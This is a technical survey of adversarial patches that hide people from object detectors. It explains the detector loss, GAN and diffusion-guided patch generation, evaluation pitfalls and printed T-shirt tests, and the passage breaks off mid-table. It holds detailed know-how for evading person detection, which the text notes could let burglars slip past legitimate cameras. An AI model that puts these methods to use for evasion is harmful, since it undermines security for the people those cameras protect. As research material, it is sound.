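# Adversarial patches made with diffusion models: how they are steered, how natural they look and how well they work

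## Background: adversarial patches, object detectors and diffusion models

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image, usually printable, that is optimized to make a computer vision model err wherever it appears. The model is most often an object detector, a program that draws boxes around the objects in a picture and gives each box a class and a confidence score. Most researchers have tried to make the detector miss a person, so that it draws no box around someone wearing or holding the patch.

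Patches are a type of adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model fail. In early examples, researchers digitally added noise too faint for a person to notice to a whole photograph, which made a classifier name the wrong object. A patch works under harder conditions, because its maker controls only a small part of what the camera records and cannot control distance, angle or light. Changes to such a small area must be large to have any effect, which makes them visible to people. Researchers are therefore interested in patches that are visible but unremarkable, such as a picture of a dog on a shirt instead of a square of colored static.

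A patch that looks like static is a noise patch, whose maker adjusts individual pixels without requiring the result to look like anything. A patch that looks like a dog may be a GAN patch, made by searching the inputs of a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator. Since 2023, it may also be a diffusion patch, which a diffusion model generates or edits, guided by an attack objective.

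Most people who publish such patches say their purpose is privacy. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, write that malicious people can use detection technology to collect personal information automatically, and propose adversarial examples as protection. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, and Yan, Zou and colleagues, in *Diff-NAT*, give much the same reason. Earlier, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, had instead warned that intruders could use a patch to get past a surveillance camera, and presented their own patch as a demonstration of that risk. Hu and colleagues also call the existence of natural-looking patches a potential security issue, and count garish colors as a drawback for attackers, who risk capture before they can act. The same methods can hide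 a passer-by from an overreaching camera or a burglar from a legitimate one.

### The attack objective

The optimizer adjusts the patch to change the detector's output. Thys and colleagues used YOLOv2, one of the YOLO family of detectors, which process an image in a single pass. YOLOv2 reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser than the input and makes five predictions for each cell. Each prediction consists of a box, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object) and a score for every class in the training data. An image of 416 by 416 pixels, the size that Hu and colleagues use, gives a 13 by 13 grid and so 845 candidate boxes, nearly all with scores close to zero.

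The patch maker wants no candidate to come out as a confident person. The usual objective expresses this as the highest product of objectness and class probability, averaged over a batch of training images:

$$L_{det}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\left[D^{\,j}_{obj}(I'_i)\,D^{\,j}_{cls}(I'_i)\right]$$

Here $I'_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ images, with the patch on the people in it; $D^{\,j}_{obj}$ is the objectness of box $j$, and $D^{\,j}_{cls}$ is the probability that box $j$ holds a person. If the highest product of these two values in an image is low, all the others are low too.

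In each round of training, the detector first locates the people in the images, and a program pastes the current patch onto each person at a fixed position relative to the bounding box. The detector then runs on the altered images, and its output gives the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel of the patch, which shows how a small change in that pixel would affect the detector's confidence. The optimizer uses this gradient to adjust the pixels, while the detector's weights stay frozen. The detector that supplies the gradients is called the surrogate detector. White-box results are measured on the surrogate, and black-box results on detectors that were not used to make the patch. Black-box results matter more to anyone who does not know which detector a given camera uses.

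Minimizing the product of objectness and class probability is conventional, but not obviously the best choice. Thys and colleagues tested three versions on YOLOv2 and measured the share of people the detector still found at one fixed threshold. Minimizing objectness alone left 26.46%, minimizing the product left 39.31%, and minimizing class probability alone left 77.58%, little better than the 87.14% for a square of random noise. Lowering the class score tended to make the detector classify the person as something else, and one of the patches that involved the class score came to resemble a teddy bear. Hu and colleagues, Lin and colleagues and Yan and colleagues still minimize the product. Wang, Ma and Jiang (2024), in *BadPatch*, object to using the maximum because it selects only one box in each image. The optimizer therefore learns about only one person per round from a photograph of five,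 which they say slows training and makes it less stable.

Two additions accompany the objective in most of this work. One is a total variation penalty, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels over the whole patch $P$:

$$L_{tv}(P)=\sum_{\text{pixels of }P}\sqrt{\Delta_{row}^{2}+\Delta_{col}^{2}}$$

For each pixel, $\Delta_{row}$ is the difference in value from the next pixel in its row, and $\Delta_{col}$ is the difference from the next pixel in its column. Total variation is high for speckle and low for smooth color, so adding it to the loss with a weight $\lambda$ (0.1 in the work of Hu and colleagues) discourages noisy images. It does not measure whether the patch resembles anything, so a blank gray square gets the lowest possible value, zero.

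The other addition is expectation over transformations, which Lin and colleagues credit to earlier work by Athalye and colleagues. A patch optimized for one exact appearance may fail once the wearer turns or the light changes. The optimizer therefore minimizes the average loss over random changes of appearance:

$$\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[L_{det}\big(\mathcal{R}(I,A_{\phi}(P))\big)\right]+\lambda L_{tv}(P)$$

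$A_\phi$ is a random alteration of the patch, and $\mathcal{R}$ pastes the altered patch into the scene $I$. Drawing new random values in each round approximates the average. Thys and colleagues rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees in either direction, rescaled it, added noise, and varied its brightness and contrast. These operations must all be differentiable so that the gradient can be passed back to the patch's pixels.

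### How researchers score an attack

Average precision (AP) is a standard score for detection quality, which attackers try to lower. A detector reports only the boxes whose confidence exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of real people that the detector finds, and usually lowers precision, the share of its boxes that are correct. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union with a true box (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) is high enough. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over classes. Attacks on person detectors concern one class, so AP and mAP are equal there.

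The true boxes normally come from human annotators, but Thys and colleagues took them from the detector's own output on the clean images, and Hu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues followed. Every detector then scores 100% by definition before the attack, and an mAP of 30% afterwards measures agreement with the same detector's output without the patch. This isolates the effect of the patch but hides how good the detector was to begin with.

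100% is also the wrong baseline for judging an attack, because anything pasted onto a person covers part of them. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a plain gray square lowered six detectors' scores to between 61.54% and 74.17%. Lin and colleagues measured an average of 72.78% across nine detectors for random noise. A patch that lowers a detector's score to 65% may therefore have done little more than cover part of the person.

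Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the detector is wrong, so a higher ASR means a stronger attack. It depends on a single confidence threshold, which Wang and colleagues, who report both ASR and AP, set at 0.5. A person whose confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.45 therefore counts as hidden under ASR, but the box still exists for AP and may still contribute to it. As a result, the two scores can rank attacks differently. In one of their comparisons on the same images, a patch called T-SEA, which makes no attempt to look natural, reached an ASR of 56.8% and an AP of 12.2%, against 78.9% and 13.7% for the GAN patch of Hu and colleagues. The GAN patch is 22 points stronger by ASR but slightly weaker by AP, where lower is stronger. Results from papers that report only one of the two scores are therefore hard to compare.

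Most of these numbers come from one small dataset, INRIA Person, which has 614 training images and 288 test images. Thys and colleagues preferred it because it shows mainly full-body pedestrians. COCO is larger and more varied, but it labels even a lone hand as a person, so there is no consistent place to put a patch. Hu and colleagues found that people in INRIA take up anywhere from 0.2% to 44.8% of the image, but Wang and colleagues call its scenes relatively simple and also test on other datasets. With so few test images, a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one patch works better than another.

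### Why noise patches look garish, and what GANs changed

The objective has no term for the patch's appearance other than smoothness, so an optimizer that can set every pixel freely moves toward whatever colors and shapes lower the detector's confidence fastest. Hu and colleagues describe the usual result as bright, saturated color in uncanny patterns, and Yan and colleagues say the same of AdvPatch. Several later papers use that name for the patch of Thys and colleagues, while others call it AdvYOLO.

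Hu and colleagues reason that adversarial patches rarely look like anything familiar because a detector trained on large collections of photographs has learned to ignore the variation in ordinary scenes, such as a floral print or a shadow across a person's chest. The patterns that still mislead the detector must then lie mostly outside what ordinary photographs show, so a patch loses some of its strength as it becomes more like an ordinary photograph. They regard this trade-off as inevitable. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much strength must be lost, and later methods are largely attempts to reduce that loss.

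Their own method, the naturalistic adversarial patch (NAP, sometimes written NPAP), relies on a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image, and a discriminator learns to distinguish such images from real photographs. After training, the generator $G$ turns almost any $z$ from the standard normal distribution into a plausible image. NAP starts with a random $z$, generates the patch $P=G(z)$, pastes it onto the training images and computes the loss as before. It then backpropagates the loss through the detector and the generator. The optimizer uses the resulting gradient to change $z$ rather than the pixels themselves, so every candidate patch is an image the generator can produce.

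The restriction is severe, because in BigGAN, the generator that Hu and colleagues mainly used, $z$ has only 120 entries, while the picture of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 color values. The search can still reach values of $z$ for which the generator draws poorly, because nothing in the loss keeps $z$ close to the values that occurred in training. Hu and colleagues therefore clip every entry of $z$ to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$. A smaller $\tau$ favors realism over attack strength. Their default of 50 is very loose, because a draw from a standard normal distribution hardly ever falls outside the range from $-4$ to $4$.

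Lin and colleagues later judged that the image quality of earlier naturalistic patches could be improved, that their own patches were more diverse, and that the older methods needed a lot of careful tuning to give satisfactory results. They also cite mode collapse, a failure of GAN training in which the generator produces only a few kinds of picture. *DAP* (2023), which introduced another kind of naturalistic patch, argues that the limited latent space of GANs (the set of all possible inputs $z$) makes it hard to find a patch that is at once effective, inconspicuous and robust to real-world changes. These critics were all introducing rival methods, but Hu and colleagues' own results support the point about latent space. When they trained and tested a patch under their full set of random transformations, the detector kept an mAP of 60.44%, only slightly below the 63.37% for a patch trained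 without any. They suspected that the GAN's latent space might be too limited to contain a patch that survives all the transformations, and they expected better generators to narrow the remaining gap to real pictures.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes diffusion models as the state of the art for image synthesis. These models learn by removing noise that has been added to images, and they don't need a discriminator. Most later work builds on the formulation in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020).

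The damage is random noise, which a fixed procedure adds to a training picture in many small steps, 1,000 in their experiments. The steps combine into one formula, so that a program can jump straight to any noise level $t$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

$x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is noise from a standard normal distribution, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. At the last step hardly anything of the picture remains. A network $\epsilon_\theta$, the denoiser, receives $x_t$ and $t$ and has to predict $\epsilon$. Training minimizes the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction:

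$$\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right\|^2\right]$$

To make a new picture, one starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser again and again, removing a little of the predicted noise each time. In the original procedure every step but the last also adds some fresh randomness. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained denoiser also works without it. Their method, DDIM, first estimates the clean picture by solving the noising formula for $x_0$:

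$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

It then adds the predicted noise back to this estimate, in the smaller amount that belongs to the next level:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

(This report follows Ho and colleagues in writing $\bar\alpha_t$ for the quantity that Song and colleagues call $\alpha_t$.) The estimate $\hat x_0$ is poor at first and improves as the noise decreases. It contains the error in the predicted noise multiplied by $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$, which is about ten when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.01 and about a third when it is 0.9. A detector's output on an early estimate may therefore be quite different from its output on the finished picture.

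DDIM is useful to patch makers because it is fast and deterministic. It can skip most of the noise levels, and Song and colleagues report that it produces good pictures 10 to 50 times faster than the original procedure. Wang and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both use 50 steps. Because the same starting noise always produces the same picture, patch makers can optimize that noise as they did $z$ in a GAN, using the chain rule to calculate how changes in the noise affect the picture. A GAN generates its picture in one pass, but with DDIM the gradient must pass through every denoising step, and storing the intermediate results needed for this can exhaust a graphics card's memory.

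*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reduced the computation diffusion requires by adding and removing noise in a compressed space. An encoder shrinks the picture to a latent, a much smaller grid of numbers, and a decoder runs once, at the end, to restore the picture with little visible loss. Stable Diffusion, the model behind many diffusion patches, works this way. It shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so a picture 512 pixels square becomes a grid of 64 by 64. Its starting noise still contains thousands of numbers, compared with 120 for BigGAN. An attacker can therefore search far more possible images, but the search can also more easily drift away from a recognizable picture.

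A prompt enters through the denoiser. A text encoder converts the words into a sequence of vectors, the text embedding, and layers inside the denoiser compare each location of the latent with each of these vectors. Rombach and colleagues use cross-attention for this:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the latent, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text, and $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. For each location in the latent, the softmax turns the comparisons between its query and the keys into weights that sum to one, and the location receives the sum of the values under those weights. These operations are differentiable, so a gradient can flow back to the text embedding as easily as to the starting noise.

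A prompt supplied in this way often has too weak a hold on the picture. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replace the condition with an empty one at random, so that a single network learns to denoise both with and without it. During generation the network makes both predictions at every step, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

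$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+w\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the text embedding and $\varnothing$ is the unconditional embedding, for an empty prompt. With $w=0$ the prompt has no effect, and with $w=1$ the result is the ordinary conditional prediction. *On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models* (2023) explains that raising $w$ above 1 moves the result further from the unconditional prediction and makes it fit the prompt more closely. Wang and colleagues give 7.5 as the default, which means 7.5 times the prediction with the prompt minus 6.5 times the prediction without it. Ho and Salimans use a $w$ that is smaller by one, so their $w=0$ corresponds to $w=1$ in the formula above.

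Classifier guidance, the older technique, uses the gradient of a separate image classifier to steer each denoising step toward pictures that the classifier labels confidently. Ho and Salimans wanted guidance without a classifier because this process can be interpreted as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier, and they wondered whether the attack partly explained the pictures' good scores. Patch makers carry out such an attack deliberately, replacing the classifier with a person detector and reversing the sign of the gradient.

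## What it means to guide a diffusion model with a detector's gradient

Guidance changes the denoiser's noise prediction at every step so that the finished picture is more likely to meet an extra condition. The denoiser's weights stay the same. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, gave classifier guidance its standard form. They wanted pictures of a chosen class $y$, such as corgis, and started from Bayes' rule:

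$$\log p(x_t|y)=\log p(x_t)+\log p(y|x_t)-\log p(y)$$

The left side is the log-density of noisy pictures that show a corgi, and the sampler needs its gradient with respect to $x_t$. The denoiser already supplies the gradient of $\log p(x_t)$, which equals $-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. A classifier supplies the gradient of $\log p(y|x_t)$, and $\log p(y)$ is the same for every picture, so its gradient is zero. Adding the gradients and converting the sum back into a noise prediction gives

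$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y|x_t)$$

When the guidance scale $s$ is 1, the formula follows Bayes' rule, and a larger $s$ gives the classifier more influence. DDIM uses $\hat\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon_\theta$. In the older procedure, which adds fresh noise at each step, the gradient shifts the mean of the next noisy picture by $s\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y|x_t)$, where $\Sigma$ is the variance of that noise.

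Dhariwal and Nichol found that they needed a scale well above 1. When they guided a model trained without class labels towards corgis, a scale of 1 produced pictures that the classifier rated about 50% likely to be corgis, but they did not look like corgis. At a scale of 10, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the pictures did look like corgis. Guidance at this scale also lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower for a closer match, from 26.21 to 12.00. However, the pictures became less varied. Recall, the share of real pictures that lie close to some generated one, fell from 0.63 to 0.44. Ho and Salimans illustrate this loss of variety with three overlapping clusters of points in a plane. As the scale rises, the samples for each class move away from the other classes and crowd into a smaller area.

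### From "is a dog" to "the detector fails"

A patch maker can use the same formula but replace the condition "is a dog" with "the detector fails". Strong guidance improved the corgi images because the training data contains many photographs of corgis. By Hu and colleagues' reasoning, ordinary pictures rarely hide people from a detector, so guidance toward detector failure is likely to produce images that are rare in the training data or outside its range.

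A picture with only one pixel shows the effect of the scale. Suppose that clean values follow the normal distribution $N(0,1)$, that $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, and that the current noisy value is $x_t=1$. The best possible noise prediction is $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$, and the formula for the clean estimate gives

$$\hat x_0=\frac{1-0.71\times0.71}{0.71}\approx0.71$$

Now let the gradient of the log-probability of failure be 1. Guidance lowers the predicted noise by $0.71s$, which raises the clean estimate by the same amount:

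$$\hat x_0\approx0.71+0.71\,s$$

At $s=0.5$ the estimate is 1.06, an ordinary value, since nearly three in ten draws from $N(0,1)$ lie further from zero. At $s=4$ it is 3.54, and only about one draw in 2,500 lies that far out. In an image, the equivalent is a combination of colors and shapes that photographs almost never contain.

The sampler moves only part of the way to this estimate in one step. If $\bar\alpha$ is 0.6 at the next noise level, DDIM moves the noisy value to 1.40 at $s=4$, compared with 0.99 without guidance. From 1.40, the denoiser's estimate of the clean value before any new push is only 1.08. The denoiser therefore undoes most of a single strong push, but guidance pushes again at every step. If the gradient stays at 1 and the steps are small, the final value is $1+\tfrac{s}{2}\ln2$, or 1.17 at $s=0.5$ and 2.39 at $s=4$. A full run starts at a much higher noise level, so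 guidance can push many more times.

The example assumes a good gradient, which is hard to get. Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on noisy pictures, whereas an ordinary detector has learned only from clean ones. *GradCheck* (2024) reports that a classifier with 99.2% accuracy on clean pictures scored 26.65% on the noisy pictures of a diffusion model, while one trained on such noisy pictures scored 64.1%. The problem is milder for a detector that examines a noisy patch, because the street and the person around the patch are clean. Even so, the detector's gradient shows how to change the noise in the patch, which may have little to do with how the finished picture should change.

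*End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) describes two ways to apply classifier guidance to noisy images. One is to train a classifier that can handle noise, which is expensive and often impossible for lack of data. The other is to give an ordinary classifier the clean estimate $\hat x_0$ instead of $x_t$. This can misalign the gradient, because the estimate differs from the finished picture.

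Even on clean pictures, a classifier's gradient may not point toward anything a person would recognize. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) repeats a proof that a classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without changing its accuracy or training loss, so training does nothing to make them meaningful. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) adds that off-the-shelf classifiers are more prone than noise-trained ones to adversarial gradients, which lower the loss without moving the picture in the intended direction. This is a defect in ordinary image generation, but a patch maker can exploit it, in which case only the denoiser keeps the patch looking like a picture.

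### The guided patch from Wuhan University

*A Guided Diffusion-based Approach to Natural Adversarial Patch Generation* (He, She and colleagues, 2024) applies guidance to person detectors. It uses a diffusion model already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, without changing the model. The model generates images of 256 by 256 pixels in 1,000 steps. At each step, the method takes the noisy image $x_t$ as the patch, randomly varies its angle, position, size, brightness and contrast, covers parts of it, and pastes it onto the people in a batch of training images. The detector then runs on those images.

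Guidance needs a probability of failure, which a detector does not output. He and colleagues count a person as found if the detector draws a box that overlaps the original one with an intersection over union above 0.5, and if its confidence also exceeds 0.5. A count of people found gives no usable gradient, so they replace both thresholds with a sigmoid $\sigma$, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1:

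$$p_A=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{IoU}_i-0.5}{T_1}\right),\qquad p_B=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma\!\left(\frac{c_i-0.5}{T_2}\right)$$

$$p(\text{fail}\,|\,x_t)=1-p_A\,p_B$$

Here $m$ is the number of people, $\text{IoU}_i$ is the overlap for person $i$, and $c_i$ is the confidence. The temperatures $T_1$ and $T_2$ set how closely the curves resemble sharp thresholds. The gradient of $\log p(\text{fail}|x_t)$ then shifts the mean of the next noisy picture, as in Dhariwal and Nichol's formula.

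He and colleagues call this a predictor of attack success rate, but it is a fixed formula and involves no training. It also estimates the actual rate poorly. With both temperatures at their default of 0.5, the formula predicts 47% success for a patch that leaves every person perfectly detected and 93% for one that makes every box vanish. It also multiplies two averages where it should average products. If the detector finds one of two people perfectly and misses the other completely, the formula with sharp thresholds predicts 75% success instead of 50%. Guidance can still work despite these errors as long as the gradient points toward fewer detections. But the temperatures also affect the gradient's size, so they act partly as a second guidance scale. He and colleagues found that lower temperatures made patches stronger and less natural.

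They made one patch for each of six YOLO detectors and tested every patch on all six with the INRIA test images, counting each detector's output on clean images as 100%. They also showed the patches to 25 observers in random order and asked which ones looked natural. The third column of the table below averages five results.

| Surrogate detector | mAP on the surrogate | Average mAP on the other five | Observers who found the patch natural |
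|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 8.96% | 27.4% | not reported |
| YOLOv3 | 33.94% | 38.7% | 80% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.37% | 36.2% | 48% |
| YOLOv4 | 15.18% | 51.7% | 32% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 14.99% | 33.5% | 64% |
| YOLOv5 | 32.92% | 49.8% | not reported |

Random noise in the same place left an average of 72.9%, so the guided patches do much more than cover part of the person, even on detectors that weren't used to make them. But guidance doesn't always find the best possible patch. The patch made with YOLOv5's own gradient lowered YOLOv5 to 32.92%, while the one made for YOLOv2 lowered it to 19.10%. He and colleagues used one default random seed, and a different starting noise might have changed which patch worked better.

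The guided patches had mixed results against older patches. On YOLOv3, the guided patch was about as strong as the GAN patch of Hu and colleagues, which left an mAP of 34.90%. On YOLOv2, the noise patch of Thys and colleagues was stronger, leaving an mAP of 2.13%, but only 8% of observers found it natural. The GAN patch looked natural to 75% of observers, more than three of the four rated guided patches and about one vote fewer than the best one. An unattacked picture from a diffusion model scored 88%. The most natural of the four rated guided patches was also by far the weakest against its own surrogate detector.

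He and colleagues also varied the guidance scale from 1,000 to 10,000, with 2,000 as the default. As the scale rose, the detector's mAP fell, and so did the share of observers who found the patch natural. The one-pixel example shows the same pattern. These scales aren't comparable with Dhariwal and Nichol's 10, because the size of the push also depends on the size of the gradient.

For the printed test, people wore T-shirts with a patch made for YOLOv3-tiny and stood one to four meters from a phone camera, next to people in ordinary clothes. The same detector found 15.38% of the patch wearers in a bedroom, 14.29% in a corridor, 27.78% in a living room, 43.75% in a street and 53.84% in a yard. It found everyone in ordinary clothes in all five places. In a dark setting, it found 30% of people with the patch and 75% of those without. The patch still worked when printed, but less well outdoors.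 The samples may have been very small, since 2 people out of 13 would give 15.38% and 7 out of 16 would give 43.75%. The test also didn't include a shirt with an ordinary picture, so it does not separate the effect of the attack from that of wearing any large print.

### How guidance differs from other ways of steering

Alotaibi and Ahmed classify attacks by the role of the diffusion model, separating attacks that guide sampling from those that alter a latent. Patch methods are easier to tell apart by what the attacker varies.

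Guidance uses the detector's gradient to change the partly denoised picture as the model turns noise into a finished picture in a single pass. *VENOM* (2025), a text-driven attack, works this way. It adds a small adversarial change after a denoising step and smooths the changes with momentum, which carries over part of the earlier gradients. According to *VENOM*, small changes at each step distort the picture less than the more common practice of repeatedly optimizing a latent or an embedding.

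The more common practice is to vary the model's inputs. The attacker generates a finished picture, measures the detector's response to it, adjusts the starting noise or the text embedding, and runs the model again. The detector is run only on finished pictures, but the gradient must pass back through the denoising steps. *AdvLogo* (2024) and Diff-NAT both optimize inputs of this kind.

Some methods lie between the two. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) guides a diffusion model toward pictures that an image classifier mislabels. It adds a gradient after each denoising step, but this has little effect in the early steps, when the pictures are too noisy for the classifier to interpret. It therefore also uses the classifier's gradient on the finished picture to change the starting noise, then repeats the whole run, five times in the ImageNet experiments. More repetitions strengthened the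 attack, but moved the starting noise away from the distribution the model normally starts from and lowered the quality of the pictures.

A patch maker can also change the patch itself. Lin and colleagues repeatedly add a fixed amount of noise to the patch, denoise it, and update it with the detector's gradient. Wang and colleagues start with a real picture, use inversion to find a latent that reproduces it, and then change that latent.

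The last option is to vary only the words of the prompt, as in the NDD (natural denoising diffusion) attack, which requires no gradient from the model under attack. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) automates a search of this kind for image classifiers. A language model proposes changes to the background, the weather or an object's material, and an image editor makes them. The search then uses the classifier's confidence scores to choose which proposals to develop further, with at most 100 queries per picture.

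### Does a steered picture stay natural?

The usual argument for diffusion patches is that the model has learned what ordinary pictures look like, so its output will look natural even when an attacker steers it. Dai and colleagues make this argument more carefully. A GAN has learned to turn random inputs into pictures, but not inputs that an attacker has moved with a gradient. Its input space is also small, so a single large move easily distorts the result. A diffusion model takes many steps, so each change can be small. In the one-pixel example, the denoiser undid most of a single push.

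Their own measurements on ImageNet support only part of this argument. *AdvDiff* raised the diffusion model's FID from 12.3 to 16.2, and the attack on BigGAN raised its FID from 19.3 to 25.4, an increase of 31% in both cases. The diffusion model kept its lead because it started with a better FID, not because the attack did proportionally less harm to it. Two other diffusion attacks raised FID by 66% and 117%, and the second ended at 26.8, worse than the attacked BigGAN. A version of *AdvDiff* that aimed for any wrong label, instead of a particular one, fooled a second classifier with 52.0% of its pictures, compared with 20.5% for the standard version, but its FID was worse, at 22.8. Dai and colleagues also report unrealistic pictures at extremely large guidance scales.

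Guided pictures can also look natural because the guidance has barely changed them, which is of little use to a patch maker. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) compared pictures made with and without adversarial guidance and found them nearly identical. The guidance had added only a faint perturbation, like the invisible noise in early adversarial examples. These pictures fooled the classifier that guided them 99.6% of the time, but fooled eight others only 26% to 35% of the time. The paper suggests that the denoiser pulls the picture toward natural images while the classifier pulls it toward the nearest error, so the result is a misclassified picture that differs imperceptibly from an ordinary one.

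Collins and colleagues then tried to rule out these faint perturbations by averaging the classifier's output over random transformations of the picture, a method similar to the expectation over transformations that patch makers use. With this change, guidance alone no longer produced natural-looking pictures that fooled the classifier. They suspect that when no such picture lies near the starting point, the gradient pushes the picture out of the range of natural images. They therefore prompted the diffusion model for both the true class and the wrong one, and had it repair the picture by repeatedly adding noise and denoising. This worked well when the two classes were similar. With randomly chosen wrong classes and a strong classifier, ViT-H, the attack still succeeded 98.5% of the time, but FID rose to 88.0, compared with 53.9 for similar classes. They attribute part of that success to visible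 flaws in the pictures.

Other steering methods have the same problem. Wang and colleagues found that optimizing with the default 50 denoising steps often made their patches lose their meaning and natural appearance. Song, Go and Jung change only the prompt, but they still use a language model to compare each successful picture with the original and reject implausible edits.

These classifier experiments altered whole digital pictures, where a faint perturbation can survive. Patch makers train under random transformations, so they give up the kind of steering that left Collins and colleagues' pictures looking untouched. The visible changes to a patch can be mild or severe. With the same diffusion model and default scale, He and colleagues produced one patch that 20 of 25 observers found natural and another that only 8 did.

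## Adding noise and denoising again between updates

Lin and colleagues put the patch through a short run of noising and denoising before every update, instead of steering one long denoising run. This lets the diffusion model repair some of the damage done by the detector's gradient. They released *Diffusion to Confusion* in July 2023 and published it in 2025 at ICIP, an image-processing conference. Later papers call the method DM-NAP or D2D. To their knowledge, they were the first to use a diffusion model to make natural-looking patches against object detectors. Two months before the 2023 release, however, Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023) had described nearly the same loop for image classifiers in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, and had already printed patches made with it.

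### The loop

The process starts with a prompt, such as "A high quality photo of a Pomeranian, clean background", and a negative prompt that lists flaws to avoid. Stable Diffusion turns these and some random noise into a picture, which becomes the initial patch $P$. Each round of optimization then has four steps:

1. The program draws fresh noise $z$ and mixes it into the patch at level 500 of 1,000, which gives $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{500}}\,P+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{500}}\,z$.
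2. The denoiser, still using the original prompt, removes the noise in three jumps: from level 500 to 334, then to 168, then to 0. The result is a resampled patch $P'$.
3. The program pastes randomly varied copies of $P'$ onto people in a batch of training images and computes the usual detector loss.
4. Backpropagation carries the gradient through the detector and the three denoising steps to $P$, and the optimizer changes $P$ slightly.

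As a formula, with $c$ for the prompt and $I_i$ for the training images, the objective is

$$\min_{P}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_{det}\big(I_i,P'\big)+\lambda L_{tv}(P'),\qquad P'=\text{denoise}\big(\text{noise}(P,z),c\big)$$

The optimizer changes only $P$, even though the detector runs only on $P'$. The program then discards $P'$ and starts the next round by adding new noise to the updated $P$. A good $P$ must therefore produce an effective patch for many draws of $z$, much as expectation over transformations requires a patch to work under many lighting conditions and viewing angles.

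### How much noise to add

Partial noising comes from image editing. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) used it to turn rough stroke paintings into realistic pictures. The noise hides the painting's unnatural details but leaves its layout, and the denoiser fills in new details. More noise made the results more realistic but less faithful to the painting, a trade-off that *High-Fidelity Guided Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2022) also reports. Meng and colleagues found that starting the denoising between 0.3 and 0.6 of the way to pure noise worked well for reasonable paintings.

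They also proved a limit on how far the result can move from the input $x$. For a version of the method that adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ without dimming the picture, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\left\|x-\text{SDEdit}(x)\right\|^2\le\sigma^2\left(C\sigma^2+d+2\sqrt{-d\log\delta}-2\log\delta\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the picture, and $C$ is an upper limit on the squared length of the score, the model's estimate of the gradient of the log-density. The right side shrinks to zero as $\sigma$ does. Denoising a lightly noised patch therefore leaves it almost unchanged, including any unnatural pattern the detector's gradient has added.

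The one-pixel example from the previous section shows what happens at higher levels. Clean values again follow $N(0,1)$. With a perfect denoiser and small steps, DDIM then returns exactly the noisy value it started from, so

$$P'=\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,P+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,z$$

Suppose the detector's gradient has pushed $P$ to 4, a value that almost never occurs in clean data.

| $\bar\alpha$ at the chosen noise level | Average of $P'$ | Standard deviation of $P'$ | Change in $P'$ per unit change in $P$ |
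|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (little noise) | 3.79 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 (nearly all noise) | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.22 |

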